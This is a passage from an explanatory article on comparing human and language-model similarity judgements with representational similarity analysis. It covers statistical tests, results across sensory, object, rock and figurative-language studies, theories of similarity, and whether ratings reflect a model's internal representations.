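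Shuffling the item labels, as in the four-item example, avoids the assumption because all 66 of a word's values move with its label. Reaching the corrected threshold requires more than 10,000 shuffles, which a computer can do quickly. The choice of test hardly matters for a score of 0.7, but it matters more for low scores such as BERT's 0.188.

Neither test shows how good a score is. Rejecting the hypothesis of no correlation means only that the model's ordering is related to people's, which is easy to achieve for a system trained on a large part of the internet.

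The study's comparisons between groups of scores have a related weakness. For example, the researchers used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, with the models' scores as the observations, to show that scores are higher within categories than between them (p < 0.021). The test assumes that the observations are independent, but all the scores depend on the same eight people and several of the models are closely related, so the p-value is hard to interpret. However, the difference is large and appears in every model with published word scores of both kinds.

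### Would other people or other words give the same score?

Bootstrapping estimates how much a score would change if someone repeated the study. To bootstrap over people, the researcher draws eight participants at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. The spread of scores over thousands of draws indicates how much the score depends on who took part. Drawing 67 words from the original 67 in the same way indicates how much it depends on the choice of words.

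The first version supports claims about new people rating the same words, and the second supports claims about the same people rating new words. Claiming that GPT-4o relates concepts as people do in general requires both, along with a list of words that is a fair sample of concepts.

Bootstrapping over people and words at the same time captures the variance from both, but Schütt and colleagues show that it counts measurement noise three times. Suppose P is the variance due to the choice of people, W is the variance due to the choice of words, and N is the variance due to noise. Bootstrapping over people estimates P + N, bootstrapping over words estimates W + N, and bootstrapping over both estimates P + W + 3N. Doubling the sum of the first two estimates and subtracting the third leaves P + W + N, which is the variance the researcher wants.

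Eight people are too few for the bootstrap to work well. Schütt and colleagues found that bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 subjects gave too many false positives because the method underestimates the variance. With eight people, the bootstrap variance of a simple average is seven-eighths of the correct value.

*A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) recommends simpler tests for researchers who want to generalise only to new people. The researcher scores each model against each person separately, then compares the models with a t-test or a rank test. Small samples limit these tests too. If all eight people matched GPT-5-mini better than GPT-4o, a signed-rank test would give p = 0.008. But comparing every pair of 15 systems takes 105 tests, which lowers the corrected significance threshold to about 0.0005, so the signed-rank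 test couldn't separate any two systems even if all eight people agreed.

The toolbox, rsatoolbox, is free and includes the noise ceilings and the corrected bootstrap. It was built mainly for brain data but also accepts similarity ratings. Its whitening feature adjusts for dependence between the entries of a matrix. The formula is for distances computed from noisy activity patterns, so it doesn't carry over directly to ratings, where each entry comes from a separate judgment.

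Van den Bosch and colleagues also advise against the ordinary Spearman correlation when a model predicts ties. Suppose people order three pairs 1, 2, 3, and a model gets the third right but ties the other two. Its Spearman correlation is 0.87. If the model had guessed the order of the tied pairs, it would have scored 1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, for an average of 0.75. Spearman therefore rewards a tie more than a guess. They recommend ρ_a instead, which gives 0.75 for the tie and an average of 0.75 for guessing.

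This could matter for models that rate many cross-category pairs 0. Averaging 24 runs breaks some of these ties, so the effect is probably larger for single runs than for the group scores.

A larger human sample would help with nearly all of these problems. With 20 people and the same level of agreement, the ceiling for the group score would rise from 0.94 to 0.98, and the sample would be large enough for dependable bootstrap tests. Ogg and colleagues put each participant's time at three hours, paid at $10 an hour, so the twelve extra people would cost about $360.

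## Do the findings hold in other domains and with newer models?

Language models also match people closely on musical pitch, colours and the look of rocks, but less closely on tastes, the sounds of instruments, sarcasm and slang. Newer and larger models usually score higher, though there are many exceptions. These studies build their dissimilarity matrices in different ways, so a score of 0.9 in one study and 0.6 in another doesn't show that models match people less well on the second subject.

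### How the other studies build their matrices

The earlier study closest to Turing RSA used the same kind of task. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of pairs of sensory stimuli from 0 to 1. The models were given descriptions of the stimuli, such as web colour codes, and the researchers averaged ten ratings per pair. In an earlier version with the same title, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) explain that every prompt also included three pairs with their human ratings, mainly so that the model would answer with a number. These examples revealed only a small part of most of the human similarity matrices, though the smallest set has only 28 pairs.

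In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and several open models rated pairs of rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. The set had 360 photographs, 12 from each of 30 geological categories. That makes 64,620 pairs, too many for people to rate thoroughly, and most pairs in the human data had only one or two ratings.

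The odd-one-out task makes larger sets of objects manageable. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used 1,854 everyday objects, which can form 1.06 billion triplets. They collected about 4.7 million choices from GPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and as many from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw pictures. The human choices, also 4.7 million, came from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Since the choices cover only 0.44% of the triplets, Du and colleagues used SPoSE to estimate the rest. The same method produced the human matrix in the Turing RSA picture tests, but in this study the models did the same task as the people.

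That task measures the similarity of a cow and a goat by the share of trials in which participants keep them together, rather than by direct ratings. The result therefore depends on the third item. Participants will keep the cow and goat together if the third item is a phone, but may well separate them if it is a calf.

Other researchers calculate similarity from ratings instead of asking for direct comparisons. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had people and models rate 240 sentences on 40 scales, such as how sarcastic or how concerning each sentence was. Each cell of the matrix is the distance between two sentences' lists of 40 ratings. Because the researchers choose the scales, the matrix can't reflect a similarity that none of them measures.

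Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) also used rating scales in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*. People and models rated 766 Mandarin words for ten properties, including animacy, emotion and space, but the matrix compares the properties instead of the words. A small dissimilarity between animacy and socialness means that the two properties have similar profiles of ratings across the words. The matrix doesn't show which words a system treats as similar.

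| Study | Items | Task | What the matrix compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marjieh and colleagues | 8 to 25 stimuli per sense | Rate each pair from 0 to 1 | Stimuli |
| Sanders and colleagues | 360 photographs of rocks | Rate each pair from 1 to 9 | Photographs, or categories of rock |
| Du and colleagues | 1,854 objects | Pick the odd one out of three | Objects |
| Bollepally and colleagues | 240 sentences | Rate each sentence on 40 scales | Sentences |
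| Hong and colleagues | 766 words | Rate each word on 10 scales | The 10 scales |

Another difference is that the first three studies in the table report Pearson correlations, whereas Turing RSA uses Spearman's. In the four-item example, the two coefficients differed by 0.2 on the same data.

Changing the task can change the result even when the words stay the same. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested people and language models on 30 words using two tasks, listing each word's features and choosing which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The two tasks gave consistent results for people but not for the language models of the time. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) accordingly builds separate matrices from a model's forced choices and its free associations, and compares each with the model's hidden states.

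### Sounds, tastes and colours

Marjieh and colleagues found significant correlations with human data for all six kinds of stimulus, but the correlations varied widely in size. The table gives the best score for each kind.

| Stimuli | Number | Best score (Pearson) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
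| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The high scores are for stimuli that numbers describe well. The eight loudness tones range from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, and a program that subtracted one level from the other would probably put the pairs in roughly the right order. Tastes and instruments are identified only by name, and the word "oboe" doesn't indicate how similar an oboe sounds to a clarinet, so the model has to rely on what people have written about the two sounds.

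But subtraction can't account for the whole result on pitch. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike, even though notes in between are closer in frequency. The models' similarity ratings also jump at an octave (twelve semitones). To check whether GPT-4 was just looking up the frequencies of standard musical notes, the researchers randomly shifted the tones by a tenth of a semitone, and its score rose slightly, to 0.95. They had also collected the human pitch ratings themselves, so the models couldn't have memorised them in training.

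The researchers judged that GPT-4 matched people on pitch and consonants, the two sets where they could check how well people agreed. They split the raters in half and correlated the two halves' average ratings, which gave 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants. Comparing GPT-4 with the consonant figure overstates its performance. By the same calculation as for the word ratings, a perfect model would be expected to score at least the square root of 0.63, or 0.79, well above GPT-4's 0.57.

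For colours, GPT-4 scored 0.84 when given colour codes, 0.79 when given the names of the nearest standard colours and 0.77 when given images of the colours. It still scored 0.53 when given only the words that people associated with each colour. Images therefore gave no advantage over codes or names.

Other studies find that models match people less well on the sensory aspects of words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched people well on features such as emotion, but worse on those related to sensing and moving. The preprint *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and links the improvement to GPT-4's training on images, which also seemed to help with touch. *Exploring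 Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on how strongly words relate to each sense. All four differed from people more than people differed from one another, and GPT-4 was closer to people than the newer GPT-4o was.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks give the model different information. A colour code specifies the colour, so the model only has to compare it with another. When the model is given the word "goat", it has to supply for itself how a goat smells or feels to the touch. Good scores on colour codes and tone frequencies are therefore weak evidence that a model has human-like knowledge of what ordinary things look, sound or feel like.

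### Objects and rocks

For everyday objects, the clearest human–model scores in Du and colleagues' study come from two open models and a subset of 48 objects. Matrices built from the models' choices correlated with the human matrix at 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, which accepts images, and 0.51 for Llama 3.1, which reads only text. The paper also reports 0.71 for GPT-3.5, 0.85 for Gemini and 0.90 for people, but these figures measure how well the SPoSE embeddings of each model and of people predict their own choices on the 48 objects, not how closely the models agree with people.

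The embeddings are more informative about where people and models differ. Each has 66 dimensions, and the researchers labelled each dimension by looking at its highest-scoring objects. All three systems have dimensions for animals, food, electronics and vehicles. The human embedding also has dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and rounded things that the models lack, although a few of the models' dimensions reflect colour or shape. The models have dimensions for narrower categories that are missing from the human embedding, such as vegetables, headwear, livestock and frozen treats.

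Du and colleagues caution that a missing dimension doesn't show that people can't perceive the property. People know what a vegetable is, but may treat it as one kind of food when they pick the odd one out. The same caution applies to the models. When asked, GPT-4 can rank colours much as people do, so a model may encode an object's colour but give it little weight when choosing between objects.

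This may help explain why the Turing RSA scores for pictures are lower when the pictures come from different categories. Colour and shape often connect things across categories, such as a tomato and a red ball, and a system that sorts mostly by category will miss those connections. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Turing RSA pictures. GPT-3.5 was also at a disadvantage in the odd-one-out task because it only read descriptions, which may leave out colour.

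Rocks are a harder test of vision because everyday category names help little in comparing two grey stones. When Sanders and colleagues averaged the ratings within each pair of rock categories, most models correlated strongly with human ratings. The correlations were modest for individual pairs of photographs, probably because each pair had only one or two human ratings, and so few ratings are noisy.

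They then used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map and rotated it to fit a similar map from human ratings. The table shows how well the coordinates matched on three dimensions and on average across all eight. CLIP and ResNet-50 are image models that can't give ratings, so their maps come from distances between embeddings. The last column shows how well each map predicted the way people sorted 120 rocks into ten categories.

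| Source of the map | Lightness | Grain size | Red–green hue | Average of eight | Variance explained in sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.919 | 0.818 | 0.745 | 0.760 | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.930 | 0.857 | 0.320 | 0.746 | 89.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.933 | 0.862 | 0.413 | 0.722 | 86.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.912 | 0.842 | 0.522 | 0.690 | 74.4% |
| CLIP | 0.861 | 0.836 | 0.089 | 0.651 | 72.9% |
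| ResNet-50 | 0.689 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.544 | 55.0% |
| Human ratings | – | – | – | – | 83.5% |

Every model captures lightness and grain size, but the models differ on red–green hue. GPT-4o's match on hue was 0.320, partly because of the method. When the researchers allowed its map ten dimensions instead of eight, the match rose to 0.80. GPT-4o's ratings did contain information about hue, but hue influenced them too little to appear among the first eight dimensions. Two systems that use the same features with different weights can have poorly correlated matrices, and the alignment score alone doesn't show whether a feature is missing or just has less weight.

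GPT-4o's map predicted people's sorting better than the map made from people's own ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings act as a cleaned-up version of human perception. That is plausible, and GPT-4o's averaged word ratings have the same advantage over any one person's. But sparse data weaken the human map, and the gap nearly closes (92.7% against 92.1%) once the researchers add ratings on five further features and allow the dimensions to have different weights. A human map based on twenty ratings per pair might well predict the sorting better than GPT-4o's.

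Qwen2.5-VL matches the human dimensions best on average but predicts the sorting worse than GPT-4o, Llama 4 or the human map. So better average alignment doesn't guarantee better predictions of what people will do.

As in the word task, GPT-4o used the low end of the scale more than people did. The researchers wrote a second prompt telling it to use the middle when unsure. Its ratings became more spread out, but they correlated at 0.923 with the old ones and produced almost the same map, because the scaling method behind the map depends only on the order of the ratings.

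### Sarcasm, slang and social meaning

Bollepally and colleagues used 240 sentences. Half were conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic or Gen Z slang, such as "This food is gas", which is praise, at least among the young. The other half were altered versions that lost the feature in question, so "bite the bullet" became "eat the bullet". The raters were 211 students with an average age of about 19. Each rated around 32 sentences, so each sentence had about 28 raters.

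The researchers scored each model in two ways. Agreement in ratings compares the model's answers to the 40 questions with people's answers, after averaging over all the sentences in a category. Agreement in structure is the RSA score for the individual sentences. They tried two prompts, and the second required a number from 1 to 10 and a one-sentence justification.

| Model | Ratings, first prompt | Structure, first prompt | Ratings, second prompt | Structure, second prompt |
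|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Ratings can agree even when structure does not. If a model gives every idiom the same 40 answers, and those answers are the human averages for idioms, its agreement in ratings will be perfect, but all its distances between idioms will be zero.

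Bollepally and colleagues conclude that humans and AI systems can give similar answers even when their underlying organisation differs. The drop in agreement from ratings to structure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because averaging over a category removes noise from the ratings score but not from the structure score. Llama's first result goes the other way, with more agreement in structure (0.49) than in ratings (0.31).

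Comparing two groups of people would show how much of the drop is noise, but the paper gives conflicting figures for this comparison. Human agreement in structure is 0.95 to 1.00 in one passage and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. Subtracting the exclusions from the recruits also leaves 221 people, not 211. Llama's structure score for slang is 0.29 with a p-value of 0.215. An ordinary test gives that p-value for 20 values, but 20 sentences make 190 pairs. The scores for single categories therefore need more caution than the overall ones.

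However, the models did better on conventional and emotional sentences than on idioms, jokes, sarcasm and slang. Llama's structure score for sarcastic sentences was 0.007 with the first prompt. Bollepally and colleagues suggest that the models rely too much on literal meaning. For slang, the choice of raters probably matters too. Nineteen-year-olds use slang, and much older raters might have agreed more with the models, or with neither the models nor each other.

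The studies seem to disagree about emotion. Emotional sentences were among the easiest for the models here, and Xu and colleagues also found a good match between models and people on emotion. But Hong and colleagues found that models and people diverged most on emotion, animacy and socialness.

Hong and colleagues looked for the difference in brain activity. A storyteller told eight stories while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of the storyteller's brain, and 22 listeners later heard recordings of the stories in the same kind of scanner. The researchers used the word ratings to predict the storyteller's brain activity, then used that prediction to predict the listeners' activity. They did this once with ratings from 20 people and once with ratings from each of five models (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1).

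The models' ratings predicted the listeners' brain activity about as well as the human ratings did, and all of them beat random ratings. The models' and human ratings also predicted how well each listener understood the stories about equally well. But the ten properties contributed in different patterns for the models and the people, which shows that similar overall prediction can come from different contributions. Animacy was furthest from the human pattern, and emotion overlapped least with what the human ratings predicted. With one speaker and 22 listeners, the lack of a significant difference in overall prediction doesn't prove that the models and the people were equal.

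The sentences also made emotion easy to identify, as in "She sobbed when she heard the news about her aunt." Hong and colleagues' raters instead saw single words without context and rated them on a scale from very negative to very positive. Good performance on one of these tasks is weak evidence of good performance on the other.

### Models after GPT-4o

The newer models in these studies are GPT-4.1, Llama 4, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen2.5-VL. Gemma-4-31B appears to be the newest. A limited search found no results for any model confirmed to have been released in 2026, so the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models with published scores of this kind are those in the Turing RSA study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

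Hong and colleagues report that larger models came closer to people in the structure of their ratings. They ranked the five models by outside estimates of size, since OpenAI doesn't publish the figures, and treated the ranking as a rough guide to capability. The trend explains about 16% of the variation in the scores, and much of the trend may come from GPT-3.5, which scored significantly lower than each of the other four models. They found no significant trend with size for ratings of emotion and animacy.

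Among the models that rated rocks, larger ones also tended to agree with people more, again with exceptions. Llama 4 did no better than GPT-4o on either the average match or the prediction of sorting.

The results were most mixed for the three Gemma models in the figurative language study. Between Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the structure score rose from 0.59 to 0.71 for sarcasm and from 0.43 to 0.69 for slang. Scores for idioms and jokes stayed relatively low, and those for emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the three models. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that size made little difference overall, but their comparison can't isolate size because each model also belongs to a later generation with different training. The gains on sarcasm and slang could come from newer training text, which would contain more of the slang the students use.

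## What must be true of similarity ratings for the comparison to work?

An alignment score shows that people and a model organise items alike only if three premises hold. First, similarity must behave enough like a distance for a table of dissimilarities to make sense. Second, a rating must mean the same thing from one pair to the next, because the score depends on ranking all 2,211 word pairs together. Third, people and the model must answer the same question. Psychologists and philosophers disputed the first two premises decades before researchers collected ratings from chatbots, but a failure of the third can probably distort the score most.

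### Does similarity behave like a distance?

Write d(a, b) for the distance from a to b. Any distance obeys three axioms:

- Minimality: d(a, b) ≥ d(a, a) = 0, so nothing is closer to a thing than the thing itself.
- Symmetry: d(a, b) = d(b, a).
- The triangle inequality: d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≥ d(a, c), so a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human judgments give reason to doubt minimality, symmetry and the triangle inequality. Minimality matters least here because RSA normally leaves out the diagonal of the matrix.

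His evidence against symmetry came from 21 pairs of countries, each with one country more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two other groups of 77 then rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with one group seeing the countries in the opposite order from the other. Average ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country came first. The effect doesn't depend on verbal habits alone. When 32 people judged whether two briefly flashed letters were the same, they wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials when the letter they were judging was part of the standard (F against E), and in 12.4% when the letters were swapped (E against F).

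Tversky explained this by replacing points in a space with sets of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A),

where f measures how salient a set of features is. The first term counts the features the two share, the second those only a has, and the third those only b has. People attend more to the subject of a comparison than to the thing they compare it with, so α is larger than β. Suppose that North Korea and China share 5 features, that North Korea has 2 of its own and China 6, and that θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 (all invented figures). The similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1 − 1.2 = 2.8, while that of China to North Korea is 5 − 3 − 0.4 = 1.6.

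The formula also implies that the asymmetry should disappear when the question has no direction. If a researcher asks how similar a and b are *to each other*, neither is the subject, so Tversky expected α and β to be equal. Turing RSA asks how related "the two words" are, which also has no direction, so by Tversky's own theory his best-known objection has little force against these ratings.

The human data can't show whether people's similarity ratings depend on the order of the items, because each person saw each pair in only one order. A researcher could measure the effect of order on the models' ratings, but would have no human measurement to compare it with.

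In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on Tversky's country pairs. They used four temperatures and three wordings for each model, which made 96 settings. They looked for settings in which the model showed the human order effect when given one order at a time, but no significant difference when given both orders in the same prompt. They report nine such settings, though their table lists eight. At their significance level, about five of the 96 settings would show the order effect by chance. Three of the eight listed settings also used the wording "how similar are", which has no direction and should have removed the effect. GPT-4 appears in the table at only one temperature. These results are weak evidence that models share the human asymmetry.

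Other psychologists kept the spatial model and added terms to it. Carol Krumhansl proposed in 1978 that judged dissimilarity depends on distance and on how crowded the space is around each item:

judged dissimilarity = d(a, b) + αD(a) + βD(b),

where D is the density of neighbours. If α and β differ, the judgments are asymmetric even though the distances are not. Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that many asymmetries reflect biases attached to single items, such as how salient they are, and that the underlying similarity can still be symmetric.

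These replies preserve the idea that similarity reflects distance in a space, but they create a problem for RSA, because a bias attached to one word affects all 66 of its pairs. If people rated everything a little less similar to "elephant" and the model didn't, 66 entries would shift in the human matrix alone. A rank correlation doesn't remove such a shift, so the score would fall even if the underlying distances matched perfectly. Density could have a similar effect. The list includes 16 animals, and people who work through it may start to draw finer distinctions among them, while a model that treats each trial separately can't adjust to the list.

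Similarity ratings don't have to satisfy the triangle inequality if the comparison uses a Spearman correlation. Tversky adapted an example from William James: Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Suppose the three dissimilarities are 20, 30 and 90. They can't be distances, because 20 + 30 is less than 90. But adding 50 to each gives 70, 80 and 140, which satisfy the inequality and are in the same order. A large enough constant will do this for any table of dissimilarities, which is why Tversky conceded that data about order can't readily refute the axiom. A Spearman correlation uses only the order, so adding the constant doesn't change it.

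Researchers can't test the triangle inequality without a further assumption, because adding a large enough constant to every distance makes any data satisfy it. In *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, Tversky and Gati added segmental additivity, which requires that distances along a line add up. Adding a constant violates this requirement, because the two parts of the line together gain twice as much as the whole. They predicted that objects differing in two separable ways would seem further apart than the two assumptions jointly allow, and tested this with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms. Their argument matters for anyone who draws a map from similarity ratings and reads its geometry literally, but it doesn't affect a rank correlation between two matrices.

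RSA doesn't require true distances elsewhere, either. The picture tests use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, in place of human judgments. These distances can also break the triangle inequality. For embeddings at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two short distances are 0.29 each, which add up to less than the long distance of 1.

### Similar in what respect?

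The Jamaica example works because the basis of comparison changes from geography to politics. This is a problem for the premise that a rating has one meaning. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the problem in 1972, arguing that any two things have countless properties in common, so calling them similar is empty until someone specifies in what respect. At an airport, a passenger compares bags by owner or destination and a pilot compares them by weight, but neither comparison shows which bags are really similar.

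Tversky's features don't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to choose them. He accepted that people extract a limited list of relevant features for the task at hand. *On the similarity of features* goes further, arguing that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can fix the features in advance or independently of context. Tversky's formula then describes a judgment once the respects in which things are compared are settled, but doesn't explain how people settle them.

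Cow and lettuce, which are both on the Turing RSA word list, could reasonably be given a similarity rating of 5 or 50, depending on what the rater compares. One is an animal and the other a plant, which suggests a rating near 0. But both come from farms and are food, cows eat lettuce, and beef and lettuce are often served together in hamburgers, which suggests a higher rating. Cow and goat are easier to rate because they are alike in most obvious respects. This may be one reason why models match people better within categories than between them, although nobody has asked the eight participants what they had in mind.

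Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner replied to Goodman in their 1993 paper *Respects for similarity*. They agreed that things are similar only in particular respects, but argued that people find those respects by comparing the things. People line up the two things and notice what corresponds, which narrows down the respects that count. Similarity can therefore vary with the comparison without being arbitrary. For instance, Medin and his colleagues found that people interpreted an ambiguous drawing differently depending on which drawing they compared it with.

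If the respects in which people compare two things depend on the pair, that answers the objection that similarity is an empty notion, but it creates a problem for RSA. People may rate cow and goat as similar for being livestock, and cow and lettuce for being food, and the RSA score then ranks both ratings on one scale. This assumes that a rating means the same thing for every pair, which is probably false for people.

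The comparison can work if people and the model judge the same pair in roughly the same respects and weigh those respects in roughly the same way. If both switch from comparing items as livestock to comparing them as food, the order of their ratings can still match. If people switch but the model judges every pair by category, the score falls. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes similarity in such tasks as "ambiguous by design". The researcher leaves the respect open to learn which respects the participant uses. On this view, a low score on pairs such as cow and lettuce is a finding rather than a fault in the method.

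A single similarity score doesn't show which features a model compared, and the model may use ones the researcher never had in mind. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), researchers asked models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They tried to predict the ratings from closeness in size and from Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. For example, 199 is much closer in size to 200 than to 899, but turning it into 200 takes three changes and turning it into 899 takes only one. The ratings reflected both size and spelling. Spelling still contributed significantly when the researchers wrote the numbers in base 4 and base 8 for three of the models.

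Participants in the word task are told to ignore spelling and sound, but the instructions don't specify which aspects of meaning to compare. Cow and lettuce are similar in some of these aspects and different in others.

### Related or similar?

A cup and coffee are closely related but hardly similar. A cup is more like a bowl, and coffee is more like tea. Two things are related if they have any connection, including use, place or cause, but they are similar only if they share properties. The same person can therefore correctly give a pair very different ratings for relatedness and similarity.

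In this example with invented ratings, one person rates four words from the Turing RSA list twice, first for relatedness and then for similarity. A higher rating means the words are more related or more similar.

| Pair | Related | Similar | Rank, related | Rank, similar | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chef–stove | 85 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| monkey–banana | 75 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| chef–banana | 40 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
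| monkey–chef | 20 | 50 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| banana–stove | 15 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| monkey–stove | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 18, so r_s = 1 − (6 × 18)/(6 × 35) = 0.49. The person's ideas about chefs and monkeys haven't changed, but her two sets of answers match no better than two different people's typically do on the real task. These four words make the difference unusually large, because in the full list many pairs are neither related nor similar, and many others, such as cow and goat, are both.

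People and models can use the rating scale differently without affecting a rank correlation, as long as both put the pairs in the same order. But if the model answers a different question about the words than people did, the pairs are reordered and the correlation falls. It also falls if the model organises the words differently, so a low score can't distinguish between the two causes.

The word task in Turing RSA mixes relatedness with similarity. The opening instructions are to rate how "RELATED" the words are, and they describe both boat and ship and river and canoe as related, though a river is not similar to a canoe. Each trial then uses the word "related" in its question but labels the ends of the scale "very similar" and "very dissimilar". A model will rate river and canoe high if it follows the question and low if it follows the labels.

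The opening instructions may not have clarified the task for every model. Ogg and colleagues put them in an initial prompt, to mirror the introductory screens that people saw, whether or not the model kept that prompt in memory during later trials. A model that didn't keep it would have had only the mixed wording of the trial, without the examples of related words or the advice about spelling. People could presumably remember the instructions from a few screens earlier.

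This could explain part of the models' weakest result. Things from different categories are often related but seldom similar, so a model that leaned towards rating similarity would rate most cross-category pairs near 0, as the high-scoring models did. It would also miss the link between ear and goat, which the instructions about parts and wholes cover. But a model that rated relatedness and gave little weight to connections across categories would produce the same near-zero ratings, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which happened.

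The picture task mixes the terms the other way round. Its opening instructions are to rate how "SIMILAR" the images are on a scale from "very unrelated" to "very related", while its trials refer only to similarity. Every trial also includes an instruction to use the entire range of the scale, which the word task lacks. This instruction should affect a rank correlation less than the change from relatedness to similarity does, unless it leads the model to give different ratings to pairs it would otherwise have rated 0.

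Testing how much the wording matters would cost about $36. Ogg and colleagues estimate that one complete GPT-4o run costs about $0.75, and the test could use 24 runs with consistent relatedness wording and 24 with consistent similarity wording. The correlation between the two average matrices would show how much the model distinguishes the two questions. Comparing each matrix with the existing human ratings would show whether either wording brings the model closer to people than the original wording did. If the relatedness version scored well above the original 0.740, some of GPT-4o's apparent disagreement with people came from the labels on the scale.

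## Do a model's ratings reveal its internal representations?

A model's responses only partly reveal its internal representations, and how much they reveal depends on the task. In a 2026 experiment with eight open models, similarities inferred from a model's multiple-choice answers correlated at 0.43 on average with similarities in its hidden states, which are the activations in its layers while it processes an input. Similarities inferred from its free associations correlated at only 0.18. Turing RSA uses pairwise ratings rather than either of these tasks, so its correlation could be higher or lower.

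RSA uses the same arithmetic whether the matrices come from a model's activations (activation-based RSA) or its answers (behavioural RSA), but the two kinds of matrices provide different evidence. Ogg and colleagues chose behavioural RSA because outsiders can't see the activations of many leading models, and they point out that it requires no assumptions about the model's internal workings. That is true if the conclusion is only about how a model rates words. But they also describe the ratings as a way to learn how models encode knowledge, which requires the ratings to depend on how the model organises the words internally.

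Their word score for GPT-4o comes from the model's answers and their score for BERT comes from its embeddings, so part of the difference between the two scores may be due to the method.

### What could produce a rating

If a model rates the similarity of "cow" and "goat" at 85 out of 100, the rating alone doesn't show how the model represents the two words. The simplest explanation is that it represents them in similar ways, but it could also give the same rating by predicting what a person would answer, or by using a method that it applies only to rating questions.

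People's ratings aren't direct readings of the brain either. A participant has to interpret the question, decide what to compare and pick a point on the scale, and each step can change the answer. When Kriegeskorte and Kievit compared a matrix from brain activity with one from explicit judgments, the two emphasised different divisions among the objects. It is therefore reasonable for Turing RSA to compare a model's ratings with people's. A high score shows that the ratings agree, but not how the model or people produce them.

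The model may be predicting people's answers, since the Turing RSA prompt asks it to imagine being a participant in the study. Similarly, if an adult filled in a questionnaire as she thought a five-year-old would, her answers would show what she knows about five-year-olds but would be poor evidence of how her own concepts are organized.

The difference is less clear for a language model, which learned about goats largely by predicting what people write. It may relate cows to goats in the same way when it plays a participant and when it answers a question about farming. Or it could give the same ratings by drawing on what people tend to say about the two animals, but use something quite different to answer the farming question.

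Removing the assigned names changed the scores only slightly, but that doesn't settle the question, because a model without a name is still told to imagine being a participant. In some trials, the model replied instead that it was an AI and not a participant. The researchers discarded these and other faulty replies, which together made up less than 1% of the trials for the GPT models.

A more direct test would drop the role-play instruction and ask only how related two words are. With 24 runs of GPT-4o, this would cost about $18. A large change in the average matrix would show that the role-play matters. If the matrix stayed the same, the model might still be predicting human answers by default, since most of its training was predicting human text. Prompts alone can't rule that out, so researchers also have to examine the model's internal representations.

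### Comparing answers with hidden states

Louis Schiekiera and colleagues did this in *From Associations to Activations*. They used 5,000 common English nouns and eight open models, including Gemma-2-9b, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. The models have 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). The prompts didn't ask the models to act as study participants. The models completed over 17.5 million trials across two tasks.

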